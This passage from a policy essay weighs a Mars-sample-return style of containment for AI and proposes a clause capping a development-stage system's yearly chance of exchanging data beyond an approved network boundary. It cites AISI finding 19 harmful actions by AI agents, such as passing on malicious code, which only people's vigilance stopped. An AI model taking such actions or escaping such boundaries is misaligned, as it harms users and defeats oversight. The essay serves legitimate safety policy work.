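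Critics could add that AI needs the Mars approach less than Mars sample return does. Mars samples would all arrive at once, but AI develops in steps, and its failures provide evidence about harm. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, which it attributed to people refusing the malicious code or opening it in a safe environment. In several cases, only their vigilance prevented something worse. Regulators could use evidence like this to set limits on specific kinds of damage, but they will never have a comparable record of escaped Martian microbes.

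This last argument works well for ordinary damage but is weaker for catastrophe. We can't tell from the outcome of 19 actions by today's agents what a much more capable system would do, and the vigilance that saved AISI might not work against such a system. The Mars method also has no record of success to weigh against these objections, because no mission has tested it yet.

### A narrower clause

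Many of the objections apply to a model in public use. They are much weaker for a model still in development, when nobody outside the company needs to use it and its developer can treat any unapproved contact as a failure, harmless or not. A clause for that period might read:

> Until an independent reviewer approves its release, an AI system above capability level C shall have at most a one in 1,000 chance, in each year of development, of exchanging any data with a computer outside an approved boundary.

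An inspector could check compliance with the boundary without deciding what the system intended or whether the contact did damage. A test that needed the internet would have to use a list of approved connections. AISI says it already uses fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. The clause also covers theft of the weights if they leave through that boundary, but not if an employee carries them out on a disk.

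The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and it is stricter than it looks. To meet it, a developer that made 1,000 test runs a year would need a rate of about one in a million per run. Automated attacks on the barrier could provide some of the evidence, but the developer would still have to argue that a new model wouldn't find a route the attacks had missed.

The clause stops applying when the reviewer approves the release. Before approving it, the reviewer has to judge how much harm the system might do, as officials would before letting unsterilised Martian rock out of the laboratory.
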